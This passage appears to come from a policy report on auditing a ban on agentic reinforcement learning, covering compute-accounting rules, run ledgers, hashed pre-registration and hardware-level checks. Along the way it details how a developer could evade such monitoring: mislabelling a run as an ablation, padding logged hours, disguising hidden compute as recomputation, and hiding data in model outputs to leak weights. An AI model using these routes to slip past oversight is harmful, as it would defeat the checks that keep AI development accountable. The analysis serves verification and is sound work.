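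They had a good scientific reason to go so far. Some methods that looked better at small budgets turned out worse at large ones, which researchers can't discover from small experiments alone. So a developer who defends a 100,000-hour run as an experiment may well be telling the truth.

The label can also change after the fact. Ai2 liked the results of its extra 21 days of training and released the model as Olmo 3.1, which made the run a final training run. If Ai2 had disliked the results, the same computation would have been counted as an experiment or a failure.

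### The example developer and a suspect run

OpenAI is an extreme case, so the example developer is more useful for working through an audit. Its 100 million GPU-hours a year would cost $150 million to $300 million at the same prices, which puts it near Z.ai and MiniMax in size. Suppose one of its jobs broke the rules by training a model with agentic reinforcement learning. This *suspect run* used 550,000 GPU-hours, nearly four times the compute that DeepSeek reported for R1.

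| Category | GPU-hours | Suspect run as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 12 million | 4.6% |
| Data generation and evaluation | 28 million | 2.0% |
| Experiments | 45 million | 1.2% |
| Failed runs | 10 million | 5.5% |
| Idle or unattributed | 5 million | 11% |
| All research compute | 100 million | 0.55% |

At INTELLECT-3's rate, 550,000 GPU-hours is enough for 2,750 reinforcement learning updates and about 11 million rollouts. Senghaas and colleagues used 480 GPUs for reinforcement learning, and each update took about 1,500 seconds, or 200 GPU-hours. An update used 256 prompts with 16 rollouts each, so a rollout took about three minutes of GPU time, including its share of the training.

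If the developer recorded the suspect run as an experiment, it would make up 1% of the experimental pool of 55 million GPU-hours. A total can reveal a run of $r$ GPU-hours only if the auditor can predict the total to within $r$, so the auditor would have to predict a year of research computing to within 1%. Nobody can do that in a field where development work went from a third of Ai2's energy use to four-fifths in one generation of models. Even a prediction accurate to within 10% would leave room for ten suspect runs.

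If the developer left the run out of the ledger, it would make up about a ninth of the 5 million idle or unattributed hours. Moving half a percent of a year's compute in or out of the idle category would hardly attract attention, because idle time varies by more than that for innocent reasons. In the four-day campaign that *Athanor* describes, jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, and the GPUs were computing for about 75%. For the first Olmo 3 reasoning model, Ai2 lost at least one of the roughly five days of its final reinforcement learning runs to instability.

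Differences in bookkeeping can be just as large. The 12,124 hours in *More Methods, Better Agents?* exclude start-up and the first round of testing, while *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* counts all the time its cluster was reserved for one stage, including start-up and recovery. A developer's departments could honestly differ in which of these methods they use, and the uncertainty in its totals would then be larger than the suspect run.

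So an auditor can't tell from yearly totals whether the suspect run took place, even if every total is accurate. The auditor needs records of individual runs and a way to check what each run did.

### How size helps the auditor

Once the auditor has records of individual runs, the suspect run's size makes it easier to find. A pool of 55 million GPU-hours can contain at most 100 runs that large. It has room for at most 374 runs the size of DeepSeek-R1, but more than 13,000 the size of the coding run in *Correctness vs Efficiency*. An auditor who sorts the ledger by size will therefore find the suspect run near the top, whatever its label. The run would also take 48 days on 480 GPUs, and many people at the company would probably know about it. Sorting works only if the ledger links jobs that continue from one another's checkpoints, since even an honest long run may consist of several jobs.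 The chance that a random sample would include the suspect run depends on how the auditor draws the sample.

A developer could make the run smaller, and it would lose less than one might expect. Khatri and colleagues describe the results of reinforcement learning with the curve

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the average reward after using compute $C$, $R_0$ is the reward at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling that the method approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $B = 1$, for example, a run that uses four times $C_{\text{mid}}$ achieves 80% of the possible gain, and a run with a quarter of that compute achieves 50%. Cutting the compute by three-quarters therefore reduces the improvement by only three-eighths. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves mainly to mathematics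 problems, so the figures for agents could be quite different, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a run below some convenient size is harmless.

The larger uncertainty is how much compute a frontier agent needs. Most of the published runs used small models or short training. Senghaas and colleagues report that INTELLECT-3 was still improving when they stopped training it, and they expected substantial further gains from more agentic training. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3.

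Companies that sell agents rarely publish how much compute they use for training. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained its Composer 2 model to carry out software tasks over many steps. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a production job that used GPUs in three regions, but gives no GPU-hours. Cursor created 25 times as many synthetic tasks for the next version, Composer 2.5, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor's product page attributes 85% of the newer model's compute to additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open base model.

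Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion. If the two took similar amounts of compute to train, and the base model accounts for the remaining 15% of the compute, a rough estimate for Cursor's additional training is 16 million GPU-hours. Some of this was further pretraining, and Cursor doesn't say how much. Even so, the estimate suggests that a competitive agent could take a hundred times as much compute as R1's published training did.

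A run of 16 million GPU-hours would take up 29% of the example developer's experimental pool, and an auditor would be very unlikely to miss it in a list of runs. The same run would have been 0.5% to 1% of the remainder at OpenAI in 2024, which is about the suspect run's share of the example developer's pool.

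## Which experiments and failed runs have to be declared

An auditor can find a suspect run near the top of a list only if the developer was required to include it. The closest existing rules cover how developers add up the compute behind a model, so that a regulator can see whether the model passes a threshold. These rules differ on how to treat discarded work, and none of them would reliably alert an auditor to an abandoned agentic run.

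### Three ways to count discarded work

The narrowest count comes from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large technology companies. Its 2024 *Issue Brief* recommends that developers leave out discarded versions and branches of a model, because the final model doesn't explicitly include any information from them. This exclusion makes sense if training compute is a stand-in for a model's capabilities, as the Forum treats it. If a developer trains two versions and deletes the worse one, the compute used to train the deleted version did little to improve the other. When several variants of one base model pass a threshold, the Forum would also have the developer report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months, because assessing every variant would be very expensive and add little information.

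The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that, as a general rule, developers should count towards that figure all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used for some discarded work. For example, if a model generates 100 samples of non-public training data and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for generating all 100 counts. The compute used to train any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or uses as its starting point also counts.

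But the Commission leaves out compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans". Its examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data whose results the developer discards. It doesn't explain this exclusion, but an obvious practical reason is that a lesson from one experiment may improve every model the company builds afterwards, and nobody could say how much of the experiment's compute to attribute to each.

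The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It can revise the list of exclusions as technology changes, but in May 2026 its page still offered only the July 2025 text, and there is no sign of a revision since. Enforcement has begun. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026.

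Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose that developers count everything they spend on developing a model and produce an itemised report that an auditor can check. They call the Forum's exclusions loopholes. Developers often train a model, test it and retrain it until it meets their specification, or train several and keep the best. The rejected attempts contribute to the model they keep. Excluding those attempts also gives developers a reason to move as much work as possible into the excluded category.

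Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out the training of R1, a model that V3 partly learned from. The example looks weaker now than it did in early 2025 because, by DeepSeek's later figures, training R1 cost only about 5% as much as training V3. The experiments behind the two models, which neither figure fully covers, are probably a much larger omission.

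Casper and colleagues also allow exemptions, each of which developers must justify in the report. Developers needn't count open models and datasets that they get free from others, partly because nobody can trace what those cost. They also needn't count work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, since counting it would discourage safety work. Casper and colleagues admit that some cases will remain unclear, such as basic research that a developer later uses in a model. This is a large grey area for this audit, because a developer could describe much of its experimental work as basic research.

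*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre, takes a middle position. It proposes counting all computation that directly updates the weights of deployed models and allowing exclusions only on clear criteria. It also warns that any definition gives developers an incentive to find methods that technically comply with it but defeat its purpose.

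### What American state laws count

California's SB 53 (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" to an earlier model. New York copied this definition into its RAISE Act through the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* reports that the Senate version became law in March 2026. The text of Illinois's SB 315 that went through the legislature, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same definition, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the signed law in similar terms.

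All three definitions mention reinforcement learning, but none mentions experiments, ablations or failed runs. New York's original Act also covered models that learned from a frontier model's outputs. The legislature dropped that part, along with a $100 million cost test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

California's law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, and it counts the computing power the developer intends to use as well as what it has used. A company that starts a run of 10^26 operations and abandons it halfway is therefore still a frontier developer. But it only has to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, so the abandoned run may never appear in one.

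Illinois law requires the most checking. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs. The auditor checks whether the developer has published and followed a safety framework and met its related reporting duties, but the law doesn't require a list of training runs.

### One ledger under the three rules

Suppose the example developer's run ledger includes these four entries:

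- An ablation removes one source of text from the pretraining data, using 40,000 GPU-hours. The team learns which mixture is better and deletes the weights.
- A pretraining run fails after 600,000 GPU-hours. Engineers go back to a checkpoint from hour 400,000 and build a released model from it.
- The suspect run trains an agent by reinforcement learning for 550,000 GPU-hours. The developer abandons it, and nobody reuses its weights or records.
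- A model generates practice problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They turn out not to help, and the developer deletes them all.

The rules count FLOP for a particular model, but GPU-hours are enough to show the differences.

| Ledger entry | GPU-hours used | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 40,000 | 0 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Failed run, checkpoint reused | 600,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 |
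| Abandoned agentic run | 550,000 | 0 | 0 | 550,000 |
| Discarded dataset | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Total | 1,290,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 1,290,000 |

Some of these entries require interpretation. The Forum doesn't discuss reused checkpoints, but the released model contains what the failed run learned up to hour 400,000, so the reason for leaving out discarded branches doesn't apply to that part. The Forum doesn't mention synthetic data either. Under the European Commission's rule, the compute used to generate the dataset counts if the developer keeps any of the data. If the developer had trained on the best tenth of the problems, all 100,000 GPU-hours would count.

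Neither the Forum nor the Commission counts the abandoned agentic run. Casper and colleagues count it in full if it was part of developing the released model. If the developer calls it basic research, it falls into their grey area and might not count. Even if the run is counted, an auditor couldn't tell from a total of 1.29 million GPU-hours that 550,000 of them were used to train an agent. The itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose might show this, which makes it the most useful part of their proposal here.

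### When AI agents do the research

The exclusion for "lessons learnt by humans" is hard to apply when AI agents run the experiments, as they did in *Athanor*. Suppose an agent uses 1,000 GPU-hours of its own inference to direct training experiments that take another 100,000. The agent finds a better schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights.

If an engineer reads the agent's report and adopts the schedule, a human has learned from the experiments and the developer can exclude their compute. If the agent puts the schedule straight into the next model's training and nobody reads the report, the experiments have improved the model without any human learning from them. The exclusion then doesn't apply, so all 101,000 GPU-hours should count under the European Commission's general rule. The computation and the resulting model are the same in both cases, so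 an auditor would have to find out whether somebody read the report, which no ledger records.

The developer might also train its next model on the agent's notes, code and results. These are non-public synthetic data, so the 1,000 GPU-hours of inference that generated them count. It is less clear whether the 100,000 GPU-hours of experiments count, because they produced the results the agent wrote about but didn't generate the text. Depending on the interpretation, the developer could report 1,000 GPU-hours or 101,000.

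Records of failures can also be useful for training. *SENTINEL*, for example, trains tool-using models on their own failed attempts. A developer could honestly leave a failed experiment out of its declaration in March, then train on the experiment's records in September. A rule that decides whether an experiment must be declared only at the time it ends would not cover this later use.

For a ban on agentic training, how a developer selects the records it trains on matters more than how many it uses. Suppose a developer lets agents attempt long tasks, keeps the records of the attempts that scored well, and trains a model to imitate them. The developer would be using supervised fine-tuning, but success on multi-step tasks would have determined what the model learned.

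### Why rules for thresholds don't suit a ban

A compute threshold helps a regulator decide which models to examine, so an approximate total is good enough. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, and the Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. The suspect run's 550,000 GPU-hours would be about 2 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s at peak speed, and reinforcement learning typically achieves a small fraction of that speed. The whole run would therefore fit within either the Commission's margin for a model at its threshold, which is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or the Forum's margin for a 10^26 FLOP model, which is 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

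Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because a compute total doesn't show whether the training was of a banned kind. At 30% utilisation, the example developer's entire experimental pool would come to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold even if all of it went into one model. A threshold low enough to cover the suspect run would also cover a great many ordinary experiments.

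Small amounts of reinforcement learning can also have large effects. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. According to DeepSeek's later figures, this took less than 4% as many GPU-hours as pretraining the base model, though Epoch AI had thought it took a fifth as much compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have been far below that threshold.

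Several exclusions that are reasonable for a threshold would leave gaps in a ban. The Commission leaves out the training of a parent model used in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. If a developer trained an agent by reinforcement learning and distilled it into a second model for release, the forbidden training would not count toward the second model's total. The Commission also leaves out the training of reward models, which score another model's attempts. A reward model built to judge long tasks with tools would be good evidence of agentic training. And if a developer reports only its best variant, as the Forum suggests, a variant that received the forbidden training may go unreported.

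Threshold rules also apply to particular models, usually ones that reach the public. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, for example, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A promise not to train agents has to bind the developer, whatever happens to the model. Epoch AI and Casper et al. both suggest, for other reasons, that policymakers could regulate developers instead of individual models.

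### A declaration rule for agentic training

None of these rules requires the declaration that a ban would need. The following draft combines Casper and colleagues' broad scope and itemised reporting with a definition based on the kind of training:

The developer must declare every run that uses rewards on multi-step tasks to update a model's weights, whatever the run's size, purpose or outcome. This includes runs by contractors, runs on rented chips, and runs that train a model on attempts selected by their scores.

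The phrase "updates a model's weights" excludes evaluations and ordinary inference, so most of the example developer's 28 million GPU-hours for data generation and evaluation would not need to be declared. The phrase does cover training that changes only a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

"Reward" means any score that affects what the model learns, whether it comes from an automatic test, a person or another model. The draft's last clause covers a developer that selects successful attempts and trains a model to imitate them.

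A task has multiple steps if the model acts, receives a response from a tool or environment, and acts again. A model that writes a program once and gets a score for it has taken one step, but one that runs the program, reads the error messages and revises the code has taken several. By this definition, developers would have to declare training a model to solve mathematics problems with a calculator, even though few people would call the result an agent. The definition is deliberately broad because if developers had to declare only training that they themselves considered agentic, they would be deciding the borderline cases alone. A declaration isn't an admission of a breach, and the parties can agree to permit training with calculators.

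The draft sets no minimum size for the runs that must be declared, because a developer could split a larger run to stay below it. Auditors can't reliably verify very small runs, but a duty to declare them would still make a deliberate omission a breach in itself, which matters if an employee reports it or an auditor finds the run by chance. California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. A similar exception would protect a researcher who misjudged a borderline task.

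Each declaration would name the starting checkpoint, the tasks and tools, the source of the reward, and the GPU-hours, as well as the checkpoints and records the run produced. If the developer later used any of these outputs to train another model, it would have to update the declaration. An auditor could look for unreported reuse by tracing models' lineage.

This would be a lot of paperwork if people did it by hand. Ai2's earlier development runs averaged about 840 GPU-hours. At that size, the example developer's experimental pool would contain about 65,000 runs a year. If reinforcement learning's share of those runs matched its share of Olmo 3's development compute, about 12,000 would involve it, though many of those might be single-step training that needs no declaration. The software that launches a reinforcement learning job already requires the model, the tasks and the reward as inputs,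 so it could fill in most of the form. The Forum's complaint about cost concerns thorough assessments of every variant, which take far more work than filling in a form.

Developers will also worry about trade secrets, since a list of experiments reveals what a laboratory thinks is promising. The Illinois General Assembly lets developers restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read documents on the premises. The same conditions could apply to declarations.

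Casper and colleagues exempt work that reduces risks, but developers should still have to declare it. The parties might want to allow a developer to train an agent to test its own security monitoring, for example, but they would have to know about it first. A developer that downloads an open model someone else trained as an agent, such as INTELLECT-3, hasn't carried out the agentic training itself. Its declared recipe should name the starting model, and the parties should decide beforehand whether the promise allows using that model.

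Of the four entries in the example ledger, only the abandoned agentic run would need a declaration under this rule. The other three would be ordinary entries. If the discarded dataset had consisted of agents' attempts at long tasks, generating it would still need no declaration, but training on high-scoring attempts selected from it would need one.

The definitions will need regular revision as training methods change. California's law requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, considering whether outsiders can verify who is covered. An annual review of the declaration rule could use the same test. For example, if auditors and developers had repeatedly disagreed over what counts as a step, the parties could settle the definition before the next year's runs began.

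## Building a complete record of runs and matching it to chip-hours

An auditor needs a record of every job on the developer's chips, because a developer that breaks the rules is unlikely to declare the run that does so. Most entries in this run ledger will be for pretraining tests, evaluations and crashes that the draft rule doesn't require anyone to declare, but the auditor needs them to account for every chip-hour.

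### What each entry should contain

Scher and Thiergart call for a registry of chip activity, and Baker and colleagues call for declarations of weights, data and code. The draft below adds what an auditor would need to follow up on an experiment or a failed run.

| Field | Contents | Where developers usually record it now |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Person and team that submitted the job | Scheduler |
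| Purpose | Question the job should answer, or product it serves | Often only in the job's name |
| Code and configuration | Hashes of the program and its settings | Experiment tracker, if researchers use one |
| Starting checkpoint | Hash of any weights the job loaded | Configuration file, usually as a file path |
| Data and environments | Hashes of datasets, tasks, tools and scoring rules | Configuration file, in part |
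| Chips and hours | Which chips, from when to when | Scheduler |
| Outputs | Hashes of saved checkpoints, datasets and logs | Experiment tracker or storage system, in part |
| Outcome | Why the job ended and what happened to its outputs | Scheduler, but only as a status code |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing the file even slightly gives a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone. The ledger can therefore identify a secret dataset or model without revealing it.

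The scheduler is the software that queues jobs and assigns them to chips. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes the scheduler database at Acme, a Shanghai AI Laboratory data centre with 4,704 GPUs for language models. The database recorded each job's submission, start and end times, final status, requested processors and memory, and working directory. The researchers worked out what jobs were for from the division that submitted them and from details such as job names, but they left some jobs unclassified. An auditor can't rely on job names, because the developer chooses them.

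Experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases can also log a run's settings, code version and results, but only if researchers use them. Keeping the code itself is feasible too. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) uses records of 500 training jobs from a 1,024-GPU cluster, including code, logs and hardware measurements. All 500 jobs shared one codebase of about 40,000 lines. An auditor could read code like that once, then focus on how each job's configuration differed.

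A full ledger would be very long. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analysed 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with 24,000 GPUs between them. The records covered 4 million jobs and over 150 million GPU-hours, or roughly 38 GPU-hours per job. At that average, the example developer would run about 2.7 million jobs a year. *BootSeer* (2025) reports more than 28,000 jobs in one week on a single cluster. As with declarations, the software that submits jobs would have to fill in most fields, and it should not start a job that has no entry.

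Each entry also needs a run identifier so that an auditor can sort the ledger by run rather than by job. Meta's clusters stopped every job after seven days at most. Under that limit, the suspect run, which used 480 GPUs for 48 days, would appear as at least seven jobs of no more than 81,000 GPU-hours each. At the failure rate of Meta's larger cluster, hardware failures would also interrupt the run about 19 times. Without these identifiers, an auditor could still link the jobs through the checkpoints they share.

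### Stating the purpose before the run

A developer that writes down a run's purpose afterwards can fit it to the result, or wait to see which jobs the auditor asks about. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering a clinical trial before enrolling patients. An AI developer could do the same for experiments with standard cryptography:

1. The researcher writes a short plan that gives the purpose, model, data or tasks, source of any reward, and expected chip-hours.
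2. The submission software adds a long random number to the plan and computes a hash of the two together. Without the random number, an auditor could guess a short plan by hashing likely ones.
3. The developer sends the hash to the auditor or an independent time-stamping service, which records when it arrived.
4. If the auditor later selects the job, the developer hands over the plan and the random number, and the auditor checks that they give the same hash.

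The auditor never sees the plans for jobs that nobody selects, so the developer gives away few trade secrets.

The hash proves that the plan existed by a certain time, but the run could have happened even earlier. For a similar problem, Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor supply a random value that the job must use, for example in its random seed, so the job can't have produced its outputs before the auditor sent the value. If the auditor sends it only after receiving the hash, the developer can't have written the plan to fit a finished run.

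A developer can still lie in the plan, but it has to do so before it knows how the run will turn out or whether the auditor will select that run, and it can't revise its account when other evidence contradicts it. A false plan would also be hard to pass off as a clerical error.

Researchers often have good reasons to change their plans, so the ledger should accept amendments, each with its own time-stamped hash. A batch of similar small jobs can share one plan, because half the jobs at Acme lasted two minutes or less and writing a separate plan for each would be impractical.

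The developer could also delete or rewrite entries later. One defence is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that changing any entry breaks the chain after it. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a prototype with a tamper-evident ledger that works with Slurm, a widely used scheduler. The prototype is designed to supervise AI agents on shared clusters, and the paper reports its performance on a single server.

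Such a ledger protects only the entries someone has made. To catch missing entries, Baker and colleagues suggest that AI chips could issue a certificate for each workload and keep a secure count of them. An auditor who received fewer certificates than the count would know some were missing. This would require very secure chips, and the researchers warn that such on-chip methods still face unsolved technical problems.

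### What real cluster records look like

Cluster studies consistently find that a few large jobs use most of the chip time. In the Meta data, over 90% of jobs used less than one eight-GPU server, and together they used under 10% of GPU time. Jobs on 256 or more GPUs used 66% on the larger cluster and 52% on the smaller one. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports similar figures for an 800-GPU Japanese cluster dedicated to one medical language-model project. Jobs on at least 17 servers, or 136 GPUs, made up 3.3% of jobs there and used 73.3% of GPU time.

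The suspect run would be among these few large jobs. So would the coding run in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, which used about 4,100 GPU-hours but lasted only 16 hours on 256 GPUs. An auditor who read the entries for the largest few percent of jobs would cover most of the chip time, including some fairly short agentic runs.

GPU time is also divided unevenly among types of job. On one of Acme's two clusters, pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs and 94% of GPU time, while evaluation made up 92.9% of jobs and 0.8% of GPU time. On the other, pretraining took 69.5% of GPU time. These figures are consistent with the small shares for final runs at OpenAI and Ai2, because "pretraining" here includes experiments and abandoned attempts as well as final runs. The figures date from 2023, and none of these studies covers a cluster that was used heavily for agentic reinforcement learning, so an auditor today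 should expect a different mix of jobs.

Job failures vary much more between clusters. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) gives the figures for the two oldest clusters in this table.

| Cluster | Failed, share of jobs | Failed, share of GPU time | Cancelled, share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philly (Microsoft, 2017) | – | over a third | – |
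| Helios (SenseTime, 2020) | – | 9.3% | – |
| Acme (2023) | about 40% | about 10% | over 60% |
| Meta's larger cluster (2023–24) | 24% | – | – |
| SAKURAONE (2024–25) | 16.9% | 0.3% | 73.5% |

A scheduler usually marks a job "failed" when its program exits with an error. If a researcher stops a run because the results are poor, the scheduler marks it "cancelled", although for this audit it is a failed run. Successful runs can be marked "cancelled" too. Konishi and colleagues explain that engineers often set the maximum length of a run too high on purpose and stop the run once the model stops improving. At Acme, people also cancelled jobs to change settings after a sudden loss of progress, or because the jobs had frozen without an error message.

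At both Acme and SAKURAONE, most of the GPU time has a status that could mean either failure or success. An auditor therefore can't use status codes to calculate the example developer's 10 million GPU-hours of failed runs. The developer's researchers would have to record why they stopped each run and where its checkpoints went.

An auditor can check some of those explanations. Meta tests its servers for faults every five minutes. Kokolis and colleagues attributed a job's failure to hardware if a test had failed during the job's last ten minutes or within five minutes after it ended. An auditor could apply the same rule to any run that a developer blames on a fault. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because many of Meta's hardware failures had no identified cause.

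Auditors can also check the total number of reported faults. Meta's two clusters had 6.5 and 2.34 failures per thousand server-days, or one for every 30,000 to 82,000 GPU-hours. At those rates, the example developer would have between 1,200 and 3,400 hardware failures a year. The rate on Meta's larger cluster rose as high as 17.5 at times, which would give about 9,100 failures if it lasted all year. A developer that reported 20,000 would need to explain why its failure rate was so much higher.

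### Three ways to match declared work to chip use

The simplest way to account for chip-hours is to add up the job times in the scheduler's records. But those records show only how long each job held its chips, so a developer could overstate the hours of permitted jobs to cover those of a forbidden one. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to test whether the declared work explains the chip use.

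**Assume efficient execution.** The auditor counts the hours that chips were active, then calculates how many of them the declared work would have needed:

$$\text{chip-hours accounted for} = \frac{\text{declared model operations}}{\text{peak operations per chip-hour} \times \text{MFU}}$$

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak computing capacity spent on operations that the model strictly needs. The auditor assumes a high MFU because, if the assumed figure were too low, a developer could finish its declared runs in fewer chip-hours than the auditor expected and use the rest for something else.

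An ablation like those for SmolLM3 trains a model with 1 billion weights on 45 billion tokens. Training requires about six operations per weight per token, or 2.7 × 10^20 in all. On H100s at an MFU of 40%, that takes 188 GPU-hours. If the ledger lists 250, the other 62 need an explanation. An MFU of 30% would account for them, and MFU varies by much more than that between workloads.

Cloud companies can use the same relationship in reverse to estimate the operations a customer performed from its billed chip-hours and a default utilisation, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests. If a developer rents chips, its bills also give the auditor a record that the developer didn't write. But a customer can divide its work among several providers, so the providers would have to share information.

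**Estimate operations from measurements.** The auditor estimates the total number of operations from physical measurements, such as the chips' power draw, and compares it with:

$$\text{hardware operations accounted for} = \text{declared model operations} \times \frac{\text{HFU}}{\text{MFU}}$$

HFU, or hardware FLOP utilisation, also counts repeated operations. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory, then computes them again. If the ablation recomputed all of them, it would perform about a third more operations, or 3.6 × 10^20. The auditor has to cap the ratio of HFU to MFU, because otherwise the developer could pass off hidden work as recomputation. The strictest cap, 1, would make honest training much less efficient. Another difficulty is that the energy needed per operation depends on the workload.

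**Matching physical signatures** means accepting only the chip-hours in which power draw, network traffic or another measurement follows the pattern expected of the declared job. The method looks promising for simple workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports detecting at least 99.9% of hidden training on one chip, though the method can fail silently if the operator corrupts the reference recordings. Experiments are harder to check because they differ by design, so an auditor would need a recorded or calculated pattern for each new kind of job.

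The first two methods don't combine well for training. One assumes that the developer has made MFU as high as possible. The strictest form of the other assumes that the developer avoids recomputation, and avoiding it can slow training. Signatures can supplement either method.

All three methods also depend on the declared work being real. A developer might claim to have run the same job more often than it did. Baker and colleagues would look for near-duplicate declarations and require them to be rare. Limiting near-duplicates suits research poorly, because researchers repeat experiments with different random seeds to check that a result wasn't luck. An auditor could instead require separate outputs for every repetition, since different seeds should produce different weights.

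### Fingerprinting network traffic

The data going in and out of a data centre could provide further evidence of what its chips did. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a device on every network link to the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic, and both sides could record when they received each hash. The auditor would keep the hashes and the developer would keep the data. Optical splitters would let each side check that the other wasn't tampering with the device or using it to send secret messages.

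The auditor could later pick any hash and ask for the data behind it. The developer would send the data to a secure facility, which would rerun the declared computation and compare the outputs without showing the data to the auditor. If the developer had altered the data in the meantime, the hash wouldn't match. If a fraction $p$ of the records are false, checking $k$ of them at random finds at least one false record with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. With 0.1% of records false, 3,200 checks would find one 96% of the time. A forbidden run that sent out only its final weights might account for much less than 0.1% of the records.

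The scheme would let an auditor compare the jobs declared in a run ledger with the code and datasets that entered the data centre and the checkpoints that left it. Traffic that no entry explained could point to a job missing from the ledger. An agent that trained by searching the live web would send out a steady stream of requests, but one that trained on software tasks stored inside the data centre might send none.

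The main limitation of Cankaya and colleagues' design for an audit of experiments is that it aims to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving, but a developer can train, test and study an agent without moving it anywhere. They also assume that most traffic consists of answers to customers, and they still need to test the design in practice. They estimate that a developer could hide data in a model's answers even with the device in place, and that in the worst case a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days.

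Taps on the links between servers could observe the training itself. But Baker and colleagues calculate that a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it could keep only samples. Nobody yet knows how to prove from such data that a cluster ran only the declared code.

### Matching the example developer's ledger

Suppose the example developer left the suspect run out of its ledger, so that the run's 550,000 GPU-hours are among the 5 million GPU-hours that are idle or unattributed. An auditor could hardly detect them from the yearly total.

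The auditor can do better by comparing the ledger with measurements of when each server was active. Baker and colleagues suggest metering each server's electricity supply, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to protect the meters. Suppose the meters show that chips were inactive for 4.4 million of the 5 million hours. The suspect run would account for most of the remaining 600,000 hours, when chips were active but the ledger has no entry. The auditor would see 60 servers active for 48 days with no job assigned to them, which is difficult to explain as maintenance.

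An auditor should match entries server by server and hour by hour rather than rely on yearly totals, because the developer might try to close the gap by adding 1.2% to the recorded hours of every experiment. The formula for efficient execution isn't nearly precise enough to detect that. But the extra hours would have to fall on the same 60 servers during the same 48 days, and the logs and checkpoints would show that the jobs had finished earlier or run elsewhere.

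None of this works if the developer enters the suspect run as a pretraining ablation, because every active hour then has an entry. To satisfy the formula on H100s at an MFU of 40%, the developer would have to declare about 7.9 × 10^23 operations. It could reach that total by claiming to have trained a model with 32 billion weights on 4.1 trillion tokens.

That claim commits the developer to a particular model, dataset and set of checkpoints, which the auditor can ask to see.

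## Following model weights and data out of experiments and failed runs

An auditor can test a claim that a run was only an experiment by finding out what happened to the weights and data it produced. A developer runs an experiment to learn something, such as which of two reward rules works better, and does not need the weights afterward, whereas it reuses the weights or data from a production run.

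Agentic reinforcement learning breaks the promise whether or not the developer reuses the results. But reuse affects how serious the breach is, and it gives the auditor another way to detect it, because tracing a product's origins could reveal a run the auditor had overlooked. The auditor also has to keep asking whether old runs have been reused, because the answer can change, as it did when Ai2 released Olmo 3.1.

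### Joining ledger entries into chains

There seems to be no published procedure for this step, but the hashes in the run ledger make a simple one possible:

1. For each job, the auditor takes the hash of the checkpoint it started from and finds the earlier job that saved a checkpoint with that hash.
2. The auditor does the same for the earlier job, and so on back to random weights or a model that the developer downloaded.
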